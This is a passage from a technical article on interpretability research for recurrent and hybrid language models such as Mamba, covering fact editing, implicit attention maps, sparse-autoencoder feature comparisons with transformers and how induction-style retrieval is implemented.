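In a transformer, *F* stands for attention and the feed-forward part, while in Mamba it stands for a block containing a convolution, a recurrent state and a gate. A probe takes *h* as input and a steering vector changes *h*, so neither depends on what happens inside *F*. Apart from state steering, the experiments therefore show that researchers can read the residual stream of a recurrent model, but not that they can read its recurrent state.

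By the same reasoning, the modified residual streams of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next may be a bigger obstacle to these methods than recurrence is.

### Finding and editing a fact in Mamba

Methods that look inside *F* have to be adapted when the architecture changes. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) adapted several of them to a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and compared it with a Pythia transformer of the same size.

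A Mamba block has two paths. The recurrent path applies a matrix *W*ₐ, then passes the result through the convolution and the state. The gating path applies a matrix *W*ᵍ and depends only on the current token. The block multiplies the two results entry by entry, and a third matrix, *W*ᵒ, turns the product into the vector that the block adds to the residual stream.

The researchers began with activation patching. A typical clean prompt was "Michael Jordan professionally played", and the corrupted prompt replaced Jordan with Pelé. They measured how much of the lost probability of "basketball" a patch restored:

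effect = (*p*(patched) − *p*(corrupted)) / (*p*(clean) − *p*(corrupted))

A value of 1 means the patch restored all of it. Across 400 facts, patching the residual stream had a strong effect at the last token of the subject in early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Earlier research had found the same two places in GPT models.

Mamba's individual components matched those of transformers less closely. In transformers, the feed-forward parts matter mainly at the subject and attention mainly at the end of the prompt. The output of Mamba's recurrent path resembled attention, with a strong effect only at the end. No Mamba component had a strong effect only at the subject, so patching did not clearly identify which weights store the fact.

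Sen Sharma and colleagues then tried to change facts with rank-one model editing (ROME). This technique treats a weight matrix *W* as a memory that returns a value when given a key. To make the model name England as the country of which Emmanuel Macron is president, ROME takes the key *k* for Macron and searches for a value *v* that leads to the answer "England". It then changes the matrix. In the simplest form, the new matrix is

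*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*·*k*)

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*, and multiplying it by a key at right angles to *k* gives the same result as before. The formula has the same form as the delta rule DeltaNet applies to its state, but here it changes the model's permanent weights.

In a transformer, ROME edits a matrix in the feed-forward part. This version of Mamba has no such part, so the researchers tried editing each of the three matrices in every layer, using 2,000 test facts. A good edit had to produce the new answer, still work when the prompt was reworded, and leave similar facts unchanged. Good edits were possible with each matrix in a range of early and middle layers, and *W*ᵒ worked best.

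ROME transferred, but only after a search for the right place to apply it. Edits to *W*ᵍ suddenly became much less effective in some middle layers, although a comparison with transformers would have suggested editing there. The patching effect of *W*ᵍ was concentrated at the subject, as with feed-forward parts, and its output does not pass through the recurrent path.

The researchers also checked how simply the two models encode facts by replacing part of each model's computation with a linear function from the subject's activation to the answer. The function retrieved more than half of the answers for only 10 of 26 kinds of fact in Mamba and 11 in Pythia, so the models were about equally linear by this measure.

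### Rewriting a recurrent layer as attention

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) showed how to derive attention weights from Mamba's recurrence, even though Mamba never computes them.

Take a text of three tokens and follow one channel, meaning one entry of each token's vector. The state starts empty, so

*h*₁ = *B*₁*x*₁

*h*₂ = *A*₂*h*₁ + *B*₂*x*₂ = *A*₂*B*₁*x*₁ + *B*₂*x*₂

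*h*₃ = *A*₃*h*₂ + *B*₃*x*₃ = *A*₃*A*₂*B*₁*x*₁ + *A*₃*B*₂*x*₂ + *B*₃*x*₃

The output is *y*ₜ = *C*ₜ*h*ₜ. Multiplying each line by its *C*ₜ gives the weight of every token in every output:

| Output | Weight of *x*₁ | Weight of *x*₂ | Weight of *x*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *y*₁ | *C*₁*B*₁ | 0 | 0 |
| *y*₂ | *C*₂*A*₂*B*₁ | *C*₂*B*₂ | 0 |
| *y*₃ | *C*₃*A*₃*A*₂*B*₁ | *C*₃*A*₃*B*₂ | *C*₃*B*₃ |

This is the implicit attention matrix. *C* acts as a query and *B* as a key. The factors *A* between them determine how much of an earlier token remains in the state. Suppose the state is a single number, every *B* and *C* equals 1, *A*₂ is 0.9 and *A*₃ is 0.5. Then *y*₃ = 0.45*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ + *x*₃. If the third token sets *A*₃ to 0.1 instead, the weights of the first two tokens fall to 0.09 and 0.1, because the model has nearly cleared its state.

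Unlike softmax weights, these weights can be negative and need not sum to one. They are exact for the given text, but *A*, *B* and *C* depend on the tokens, so a weight does not predict what would happen if a researcher replaced the token. Ordinary attention weights have the same limitation.

Another difficulty is the number of maps. A transformer has one map per attention head, whereas the original Mamba has one per channel. *LaTIM* (2025), which develops a way to measure how tokens influence each other in Mamba, gives the example of a small model with 48 layers and 1,024 channels per layer. A single text then produces about 49,000 maps, too many to inspect by hand. Mamba-2 has fewer because it groups channels into heads.

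The table also leaves out the convolution and the gate. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, added both and extended the approach to RWKV and Griffin, another recurrent design. Write *w*₃₁, *w*₃₂ and *w*₃₃ for the weights in the last row, *g*₃ for the gate, *c* for the coefficients of the convolution and *z* for the factors from the activation function after it. The full weight of the first token in the third output is then

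*g*₃(*w*₃₁*z*₁*c*₀ + *w*₃₂*z*₂*c*₁ + *w*₃₃*z*₃*c*₂)

The first token contributes through all three terms because the convolution has already mixed it into its neighbours.

Zimerman and colleagues tested the fuller version mainly on image models. They used the weights to map the parts of a picture that mattered for the model's classification, then compared each map with the outline of the object. The average overlap was 62.5 percent for maps that used all components, 53.2 percent for maps that used only the recurrent part and 60.6 percent for maps from a comparable transformer. Overlap shows that a map looks sensible to people, but the model may have relied on something else, so they also masked the pixels ranked most relevant. Accuracy fell faster with their maps than with those from the earlier formulation, which is better evidence than overlap that the maps identify what the model uses.

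The three-term formula explains why another transformer method did not carry over to Mamba. In attention knock-out, researchers set the attention between two tokens to zero and see whether the model can still answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried to imitate this in Mamba by subtracting the direct contribution, which corresponds to *w*₃₁. The model could often still refer to the supposedly blocked token because information leaked through its neighbours. Subtracting the other terms is difficult because *z*₂ and *z*₃ also depend on the first token.

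In one study, researchers replaced a token's input to the recurrent path with an average value, which stops that path from carrying the token's specific information to later tokens. The results broadly matched the flow of factual information in GPT models. But this intervention affects every later token at once, so the researchers could not isolate the information that reaches the final token directly.

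Later work has built on the implicit attention matrix. For example, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find activations in Mamba that improve benchmark scores when amplified.

### Larger models and hybrids

The language models in these 2024 experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 400 times as many. The tested models were also purely recurrent, unlike the hybrids that developers now release. Paulo and colleagues note that they did not test tools for tracing circuits, and their three methods did not include sparse autoencoders. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists basic questions about recurrent states as open, including how the states store and update information, whether they use superposition, and how to trace causes from one update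 to the next.

The implicit attention algebra does extend to the recurrent layers in current hybrids. For a Gated DeltaNet layer, unrolling the update of the state gives the first token this weight in the third output:

β₁*k*₁ᵀ*M*₂*M*₃*q*₃, with *M*ₜ = αₜ(*I* − βₜ*k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ)

The result is a single number for each state matrix. Qwen3.5-9B has 32 state matrices in each of its 24 recurrent layers, which makes 768 maps. That is far more manageable than in the original Mamba, but these layers also contain a convolution, so leakage remains a problem.

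Activation patching has also worked on newer and larger models. Zeng and colleagues gave hybrid models a short dictionary with entries such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, they copied the output of three consecutive recurrent layers at the last token from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another. The model then answered with the first key's value in 99 percent of cases. Copying the recurrent state could also redirect the answer. They tested models of up to 27 billion parameters, though on a deliberately simple task.

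Patching or removing one recurrent layer at a time had little effect, except when the first layer was removed, so the researchers had to work with blocks of layers. Even then, measuring only accuracy could hide a block's role. When they disabled the same three layers in Qwen3.5-9B, the model still answered every question correctly, but the next attention layer's weight on the right dictionary entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. Later attention layers made up for the loss.

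Zeng and colleagues also stopped the model after successive layers and applied the final conversion directly, which amounts to a logit lens. The correct value rarely ranked first among all possible tokens, so they compared only the values in the dictionary. Even then, accuracy sometimes fluctuated from one attention layer to the next. They suggest that the final conversion may not decode some intermediate activations correctly, which is the problem the tuned lens was designed to correct.

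## Do different architectures learn the same features?

Steering, lenses and patching work on recurrent models, but this does not show that those models contain the features researchers found in transformers. To test this, researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on both kinds of model and matched the resulting features. In one such comparison of small models, features matched almost as well between architectures as between two training runs of the same architecture, though the features that matched best were also the simplest.

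### Matching the features of Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M. Both models were trained on the same dataset, use the same tokenizer and have a 768-dimensional residual stream. Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer, for a total of 36 autoencoders.

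They then ran both models on one million tokens of web text and recorded how strongly each feature was active on each token. If *u* and *v* are the strengths of two features, their correlation is

*r* = average of (*u* − *ū*)(*v* − *v̄*) / (σᵤσᵥ)

where *ū* and *v̄* are the averages over all tokens and σᵤ and σᵥ the standard deviations. The correlation is 1 if the strengths rise and fall in exact proportion, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For each of Pythia's 294,912 features, the researchers searched all 589,824 Mamba features for the one with the highest correlation. These best correlations averaged 0.74, and more than 30 percent of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95.

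If features were simply on or off, and two of them were each active on 1,000 of the million tokens, a correlation of 0.74 would mean that both were active on about 740 of the same tokens. Two unrelated features this rare would both be active on about one token, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the matches.

The depths of the matching features support the same view. For example, the best match for a feature in Pythia's layer 4 was usually around Mamba's layer 8, which is the same relative depth, even though the search did not use depth. When Wang and colleagues compared single neurons instead of autoencoder features, they found almost no similarity between the models.

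### Isolating the effect of architecture

Most of the 0.26 gap between a correlation of 0.74 and a perfect match is not due to architecture. Autoencoders and language models both start training from random weights, so chance affects the results. To estimate these effects, Wang and colleagues repeated the search with a second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia model, and again with autoencoders on a Pythia model trained from a different random seed.

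| Where the search looked for matches to Pythia's features | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | Autoencoder training | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia model | Autoencoder training and model training | 0.76 |
| Mamba | Autoencoder training, model training and architecture | 0.74 |

Even with the same language model, the average is only 0.81, so retraining the autoencoders accounts for 0.19 of the shortfall from 1. Retraining the language model lowers the average by another 0.05, to 0.76. Changing the architecture lowers it by 0.02 more, to 0.74, and only this last drop is evidence about architecture. This breakdown is rough because the effects may not simply add up, but it gives a sense of their relative size.

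The measured gap may be somewhat too small because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia. This gave the search in Mamba twice as many candidates as the search in the other Pythia model, and the best match from a larger pool tends to score higher. Searching in the opposite direction, from Mamba's features to Pythia's, gave even higher correlations. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's larger share of simple features, so we can't use the result to judge how much pool size matters.

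Individual features also vary around the average. For more than 60 percent of Pythia's features, the best correlation was nearly the same in Mamba as in the other Pythia model. For 90 percent, it was between 0.22 lower and 0.14 higher in Mamba. The remaining 10 percent differed more, and those might be the features a safety researcher cares about. Repeating the comparison with RWKV gave similar but slightly lower correlations.

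### Why complex features match less well

Wang and colleagues inspected matched pairs by hand and found that features with correlations near 1 mostly represented a single token (such as an opening parenthesis), a word ending or a digit. Features with a broader theme usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no recognisable meaning. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity from the examples that activated it most strongly, and features rated more complex tended to have lower correlations.

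One reason is that correlation compares how strongly features activate, not just which tokens activate them. Two features for an opening parenthesis can hardly differ in strength, but two features for friendship can. Suppose both friendship features are active on the same rare passages, but one has strength 4 on half of them and 1 on the rest, while the other has strength 1 on the first half and 4 on the rest. Their correlation is only about 0.47, even though a person would give both the same label. A low correlation for a complex feature can therefore understate how similar the two models are.

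But the models also seem to differ more in their complex features. Complexity lowered the correlation less when both sets of autoencoders were trained on the same Pythia model than when they were trained on two different models. If the measure were the only problem, complexity should matter about equally in both cases. So part of the disagreement probably arises when the language models are trained, even if they share an architecture.

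Wang and colleagues subtract the correlation found in the other Pythia model to cancel the effect of complexity. This works for an individual feature, but the average still mixes simple features, which match almost everywhere, with complex ones. The gap for complex features could therefore be considerably larger than the average gap of 0.02.

### A claim of 99.98 percent alignment

A more recent comparison appears to give a much stronger result. Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* that 99.98 percent of Mamba-130M's features align with features of Pythia-70M. They used ten million tokens of Wikipedia text and took activations from the middle layer of each model. Their dictionaries had 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia.

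They ignored strength and counted a feature as active on a token whenever its value was above zero. For two features, they then calculated the Jaccard similarity:

*J* = tokens on which both are active / tokens on which at least one is active

Nagaraj and colleagues scored each Mamba feature by its best match in Pythia, on a scale where identical features score 1. The scores all lay between 0.234 and 0.412. They called a feature aligned if its score exceeded 0.35, and 12,285 of the 12,288 features did, but none would have passed a threshold of 0.42. They set the threshold after seeing the range of scores, and they acknowledge that it describes their data rather than an absolute standard.

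Whether a score just above 0.35 is impressive depends on how often the features are active. Suppose two features are each active on 1,000 tokens and share *s* of them. At least one is active on 2,000 − *s* tokens, so a score of 0.38 requires

*s* / (2,000 − *s*) = 0.38, which gives *s* ≈ 551

Two unrelated features this rare would almost never coincide in ten million tokens, so sharing 551 tokens would be strong evidence of a real connection. Frequent features coincide more often by chance. If two unrelated features are each active on a fraction *p* of tokens, both are active on a fraction *p*² and at least one on 2*p* − *p*², so the expected score is *p* / (2 − *p*).

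| Share of tokens on which each feature is active | Score expected from unrelated features |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.00005 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 38% | 0.23 |
| 52% | 0.35 |
| 58% | 0.41 |

Unrelated features that are active on 38 to 58 percent of tokens would thus produce the whole range of observed scores. If a Pythia feature were active on every token, a Mamba feature active on 36 percent of tokens would count as aligned with it.

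The paper does not report how often its features are active. Nagaraj and colleagues used an L1 penalty for Mamba to make activity rare, but how rare depends on the strength of the penalty and on training. Their examples do not show how often features are active either, because they show where a feature is strongest, while the score counts even the faintest activity.

The narrow range of scores is somewhat suspicious. Nearly all of them fall between 0.35 and 0.412, but Mamba and Pythia should have both single-token features that match almost perfectly, as Wang and colleagues found, and meaningless features that hardly match at all. Frequent activity would explain the narrow range, but so could other causes, such as faint activity that differs between the two autoencoders.

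The study also has no random baseline. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that future work sample random pairs of features, but that baseline would be too low because each reported score is the best of 32,768 candidates. A fairer baseline would pair one model's activations with the wrong documents and repeat the entire search, though publishing the activation frequencies would be easier.

Nagaraj and colleagues base a tentative account of architectural differences on the only three features that fell below the threshold. One Mamba feature activated most strongly on web address slashes, hyphens in school grades and capital letters in foreign words, while its closest Pythia feature activated most strongly on line breaks after times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to merge unrelated formatting details. But Mamba's dictionary was also less than half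 the size of Pythia's, which can have the same effect. They acknowledge this and present their explanation as a hypothesis. Without the missing frequencies and a baseline, the 99.98 percent figure adds very little to the evidence from Wang and colleagues.

### Two autoencoders on one model

The largest source of disagreement in the experiment by Wang and colleagues was the autoencoder itself. Paulo and Belrose studied this directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by training autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and varying only the random seed.

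The study compared the features' directions rather than their activity on text. An algorithm matched the features of two dictionaries one-to-one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42 percent of features were shared for dictionaries of about 32,000 features on Pythia-160M, and 30 percent for dictionaries of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

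Adding more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so they were not just noise.

These figures do not apply directly to the comparison of Pythia with Mamba. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the type Wang and colleagues used, learned the same features more often. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used L1 autoencoders with smaller dictionaries, had found that more than 90 percent of features recurred. Still, if a Pythia feature has no match in Mamba's dictionary, the autoencoder may well have missed a feature that Mamba has.

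Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more hopeful results. In its experiments, the features that recurred across seeds carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms of text.

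The unstable features also lay in regions of activation space that did recur. Two dictionaries may represent the same region with different directions, just as two people can describe the same location on a map by its distance north and east or by its distance north-east and south-east. Matching features one by one across architectures would count these cases as failures, whereas comparing regions might show agreement. But a label or steering vector that depends on one particular direction would still not transfer.

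### Features in untrained networks

Similar features could also come from the text rather than from anything the models learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature, then tried to identify from that explanation which marked tokens activated the feature.

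In many settings, features of the randomised models scored about as well as those of the trained ones. The difference was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in the larger ones, up to 6.9 billion parameters. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance. Apparently, a network needs little more than a consistent vector for each token to produce features that people can describe.

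The randomised models did have different features from the trained ones. Their features were mostly active on one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

This matters for the best matches between Pythia and Mamba, which were also mostly single-token features. Even before training, both models turn an opening parenthesis into a distinctive vector and carry it along the residual stream. Autoencoders on the two untrained models might therefore find parenthesis features that match almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues did not include untrained models, so nobody can tell how much of the 0.74 reflects learning. Using a second Pythia model as a baseline doesn't solve the problem, because features that match without any learning do so in both comparisons and shrink the gap between 0.76 and 0.74.

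### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The comparisons of Pythia with Mamba and RWKV used very small models, with at most 169 million parameters. Larger models should be more alike if a broader conjecture is correct. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different architectures, training objectives and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Under this hypothesis, networks trained on images and networks trained on text come to represent the same world that produced both kinds of data.

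Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to find it, whatever their architecture. Neural networks also tend towards simple solutions, which rules out many of the remaining ways to fit the data.

Huh and colleagues' main test compares image models with language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they find the ten most similar pictures according to the image model, and for its caption, the ten most similar captions according to the language model. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Better language models agreed more with image models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give a score of about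 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or large unexplained differences.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Measures that compare all distances at once give even unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the width of the model relative to the number of examples. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best pair. Two models with 12 and 24 layers offer 288 pairs, and the best of 288 chance scores will be higher than a typical one. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle which picture belongs to which caption, repeat the calculation many times, and count only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produce. The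 comparison by Nagaraj and colleagues lacks this kind of baseline. After the correction, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

Even this agreement may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that ten neighbours among about 1,000 pictures are the nearest one percent. With so few pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may just be another car. When they searched among 15 million examples instead, the score for one image model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The image model could now find a car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same make of car.

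This criticism is a weaker objection to the claim that different architectures share features. Recurrent models and transformers usually learn from the same kind of text, and Koepke and colleagues found that models trained on the same kind of data remained much more similar in the larger search, with scores from 0.35 to 0.62. In a separate test of fine distinctions within categories, six language models agreed almost completely. But these experiments compared kinds of data and did not isolate architecture. One pair in the larger search was a 3-billion-parameter and a 13-billion-parameter version of the same transformer. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models may converge partly because developers share goals and choose designs that suit the available hardware.

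Researchers still disagree about which measure of similarity to use. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tests whether models represent the same items as related separately from whether the distances between items match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes four studies that applied different criteria and reached conflicting conclusions about the same models. For interpretability, the right criterion depends on the task. To move a probe from a transformer to a recurrent model, for instance, researchers need a linear map between the two models' activations. Such a map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so it may exist even where an item's nearest neighbours differ between the models. Even if the neighbours matched perfectly, that would not show which directions the rest of the model uses.

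### From shared activity to shared function

Two features can be active on the same inputs and still represent different things, as with the earlier example of the fur-texture and dog-body detectors. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a more general form of this objection to the Platonic hypothesis, arguing that similar internal structures do not establish that two models represent the same thing. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would need to analyse representations through the tasks they serve.

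Mohan and colleagues compared circuits in Mamba and a transformer and report a similarity of 0.78 in activation but only 0.23 in function. They considered just 5 percent of features transferable. That figure depends on a criterion for transfer, while the 99.98 percent figure depends on a threshold, so the two measure different things and neither is a general estimate.

Wang and colleagues intervened on the induction mechanism but did not check in general whether changing both members of a matched pair affects the two models' outputs in the same way. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note that even removing a feature the model uses may have no visible effect, because another pathway does the same job. They also stress that finding a feature in multiple dictionaries does not show that researchers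 have interpreted it correctly.

Even when architectures share features, this may save researchers little work. Wang and colleagues had to train 24 new autoencoders on Mamba before they could match its features to Pythia's. A match can make interpretation easier, since researchers could copy the label from the transformer's feature and check it. But the closest matches are mostly features for single tokens, which are the easiest to label from scratch. Copying labels would save more effort for complex features, where the matches are less reliable.

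## Do different architectures reach the answer by the same mechanism?

Two models can share features and still work out their answers differently. To compare how they do it, researchers need a task that every architecture can attempt and whose right answer they control. Most use retrieval from context, in which a model must find something that came earlier in the same text. Take the sequence

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

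Each letter comes with a number, and the last letter repeats an earlier one, so the next token should be 3. The letters are the keys, the numbers are the values, and the final C is the query. (Attention layers have vectors with the same three names because those vectors play similar roles.)

One would also expect architectures to differ most in retrieval. An attention head can read the vectors at C and 3 from any later position, whereas a recurrent layer must have stored the pair before the final C shows which pair to retrieve.

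### Induction in a transformer

Transformers solve this task by induction, the two-head mechanism that completes "Dursley" after the second "D". The earlier head records at the 3 that the previous token was C. At the final C, the later head attends to that 3 and raises the logit of 3.

The two heads must be in different layers, because the later head can only find a mark that an earlier layer has written. Between the two layers, the vector at 3 holds the link from 3 to C. Researchers can test this by corrupting the first C, which should make the model fail, and then restoring the vector at 3 after the earlier layer, which should make the model succeed again.

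### Induction in Mamba

Mamba has no attention heads, but Wang and colleagues found an induction mechanism in the 130-million-parameter Mamba model whose features they had matched to Pythia's. They used path patching, a form of activation patching in which the replaced activation can affect the output only along chosen paths, while all other activations keep their values from the clean run.

The researchers worked backwards from the answer. In terms of the example, they first changed the recurrent state just before the final C, one layer at a time. Changing the state in layer 17 lowered the logit of the right answer most. Changing it in layer 20 had a weaker effect, and in most other layers almost none. They then checked which earlier token had brought the information into layer 17's state and found that it was F, the token after 3.

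The short convolution lets F carry information about the pair. It has a width of four, so it combines F with 3, C and 2. Corrupting its input from either C or 3 changed the model's prediction considerably. The convolution therefore joins C and 3, the layer writes the pair into its state while processing F, and the model retrieves it at the final C.

Wang and colleagues call the delay "off-by-one". It seems unnecessary, since the convolution already covers both C and 3 when the model processes 3. They could not explain the delay, but they saw early signs of it in a second task.

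They conclude that Mamba and transformers use the same induction algorithm, because both combine a token with its predecessor, store the result as a key and a value, and look it up later. The comparison is qualitative and covers one small Mamba model. Even so, it shows two details on which the transformer account would have misled a researcher. The account puts the link at token 3 and spreads the work over two layers, whereas Mamba stores the link one token later and needs only one layer.

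### A mechanism that first looked different

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, compared seven architectures on the same kind of sequence. They trained small models from scratch on texts with 32 key-value pairs and one query, and measured the probability each model gave to the right answer. At each architecture's best width, this was 100 percent for attention, 98.9 percent for Based (which alternates short convolutions with linear attention), 90.3 percent for Mamba and 85.3 percent for DeltaNet. Of the other three, Hyena did best, at 29.9 percent.

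To see how the successful models reached the answer, the researchers corrupted the key in the text and then restored the original vector at one position, just before the second layer. The table shows the probability of the right answer, in percent, for models with 256-dimensional vectors.

| Architecture | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at the key | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
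|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

In attention and Based, restoring the vector at the value brings the answer back, as induction predicts. In Mamba and DeltaNet, only restoring the vector at the query does this, so the first layer must already have moved the needed information to the end of the text. Arora and colleagues called this "direct retrieval" and at first treated it as a different mechanism from induction.

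But this label does not explain what happens inside the layer. Arora and colleagues noticed that Based and Mamba both contain short convolutions, and that in Based the convolution links each key to its value, so they trained Mamba models with narrower convolutions. The models learned the task with a width of two or more, but failed with no convolution or with a width of one, which gives the convolution no access to the previous token.

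The researchers then patched the output of the convolution inside each Mamba layer. In nine of the ten trained models that performed well enough to analyse, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key to the token after the value, the same off-by-one position that Wang and colleagues had found in a model trained on ordinary text. In the tenth, the second layer's convolution moved this information to the value. Arora and colleagues concluded that Mamba does use induction after all.

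The first round of patching was accurate, but it could only detect information passing between layers. It missed the intermediate result of induction in Mamba because Mamba completes both steps within one layer. Any claim that two architectures use different mechanisms therefore depends on how finely researchers examined their internals.

### The task also affects the mechanism

In the letters-and-numbers task, each value directly follows its key, which suits a short convolution. Ordinary language is less regular. A model should complete "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by" with "John", but other words can come between the name and the food. Arora and colleagues imitated this by generating texts from an artificial grammar that varies the distance between key and value.

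Most architectures used the same mechanism as before. Mamba matched or beat all the others at every width, and this time it could also learn the task without convolutions. At width 256, this version gave the right answer a probability of 93.4 percent, compared with 92.2 percent for Based. Restoring the vector at the value now recovered most of the lost probability. Without convolutions, Mamba had learned induction over two layers, as a transformer does.

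The same architecture can therefore arrange the algorithm in at least two ways, depending on the task and on one small part of the layer. Even with architecture and task both fixed, one of the ten Mamba models differed from the rest. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had reported mixed evidence for universality in small networks trained on group operations (mathematical rules for combining two elements into a third). Researchers can train many of these toy networks and study each closely, but their training leaves out most of what a language model learns.

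### Why Mamba still retrieves less reliably

Mamba can share an algorithm with transformers and still have different strengths and weaknesses. Its retrieval is weaker, and the limited capacity of its fixed-size state, the usual explanation, does not seem to fully account for this. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested two Mamba-2 models, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, on a phonebook task in which the prompt gives the name to look up before the phonebook begins. The model then needs to remember only one number, so capacity should not be a problem, but accuracy still fell as the phonebook got longer.

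The difficulty lies in deciding what to write into the state. In slightly simplified form, the update is

*h*ₜ = exp(Δₜ*A*)*h*ₜ₋₁ + Δₜ*B*ₜ*x*ₜ

where *A* is negative and the layer computes the gate Δₜ from the current token's vector. Suppose *A* is −1. With Δₜ = 0.1, the layer keeps about 90 percent of the old state and writes little. With Δₜ = 3, it keeps about 5 percent and writes a lot. An ideal model would open the gate at the requested number and nearly close it for all the others.

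To do this, the model must recognise the right entry early enough. Yarden and colleagues placed the word "target" before that entry, which more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phonebooks. They then ran the model without the word but, only at the ten digits of the phone number, used the gate values from the run with the word. This raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the word. Copying gate values from the run without the word into the run with it removed the benefit.

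Without the extra word, nearly ten layers passed before a probe could reliably detect from a token's vector whether the token belonged to the requested entry. The gates reflected this only several layers later, after some of the layers whose state updates mattered most for retrieval. Yarden and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the gate's design or the models' training.

The account of transformer induction would not have led a researcher to look for this problem, because a transformer can select at the end which earlier token to use and so has no gate that must open at the right moment. The shared algorithm can help researchers understand why Mamba succeeds, but they also need to study Mamba's own components to understand its failures.

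### Do attention layers do all the retrieval in hybrids?

Hybrid models have both recurrent and attention layers, and either could learn to do retrieval during training. Michalak and Abreu argued in 2025 that only the attention layers do. They switched off attention heads in two RecurrentGemma models and in Jamba while the models searched for a fact hidden in irrelevant text. With every head off, accuracy fell to zero in all three models. Repeating the text and the question in the prompt, a technique that can help recurrent models, did not restore accuracy.

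Jamba still retrieved almost perfectly with about 15 percent of its attention heads, and it scored only six points below normal on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. It scored about 42 points below normal with no attention heads.

These results show that the three models need attention for retrieval, but they don't show that recurrent layers contribute nothing. If a task needs two parts working together, removing either one will make the model fail. For example, Zeng and colleagues removed only the first recurrent layer from four Qwen3.5 and Granite hybrids, and accuracy fell to 0.05 or less with all the attention layers still in place. By Michalak and Abreu's reasoning, this would mean that retrieval in these models depends on the recurrent layers.

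Zeng and colleagues instead identified what each part does. In their dictionary task, the model completes a sentence such as "The value of mango is", so the key, "mango", is not the final token. Some part of the model has to carry "mango" to the end of the sentence before an attention layer can look it up.

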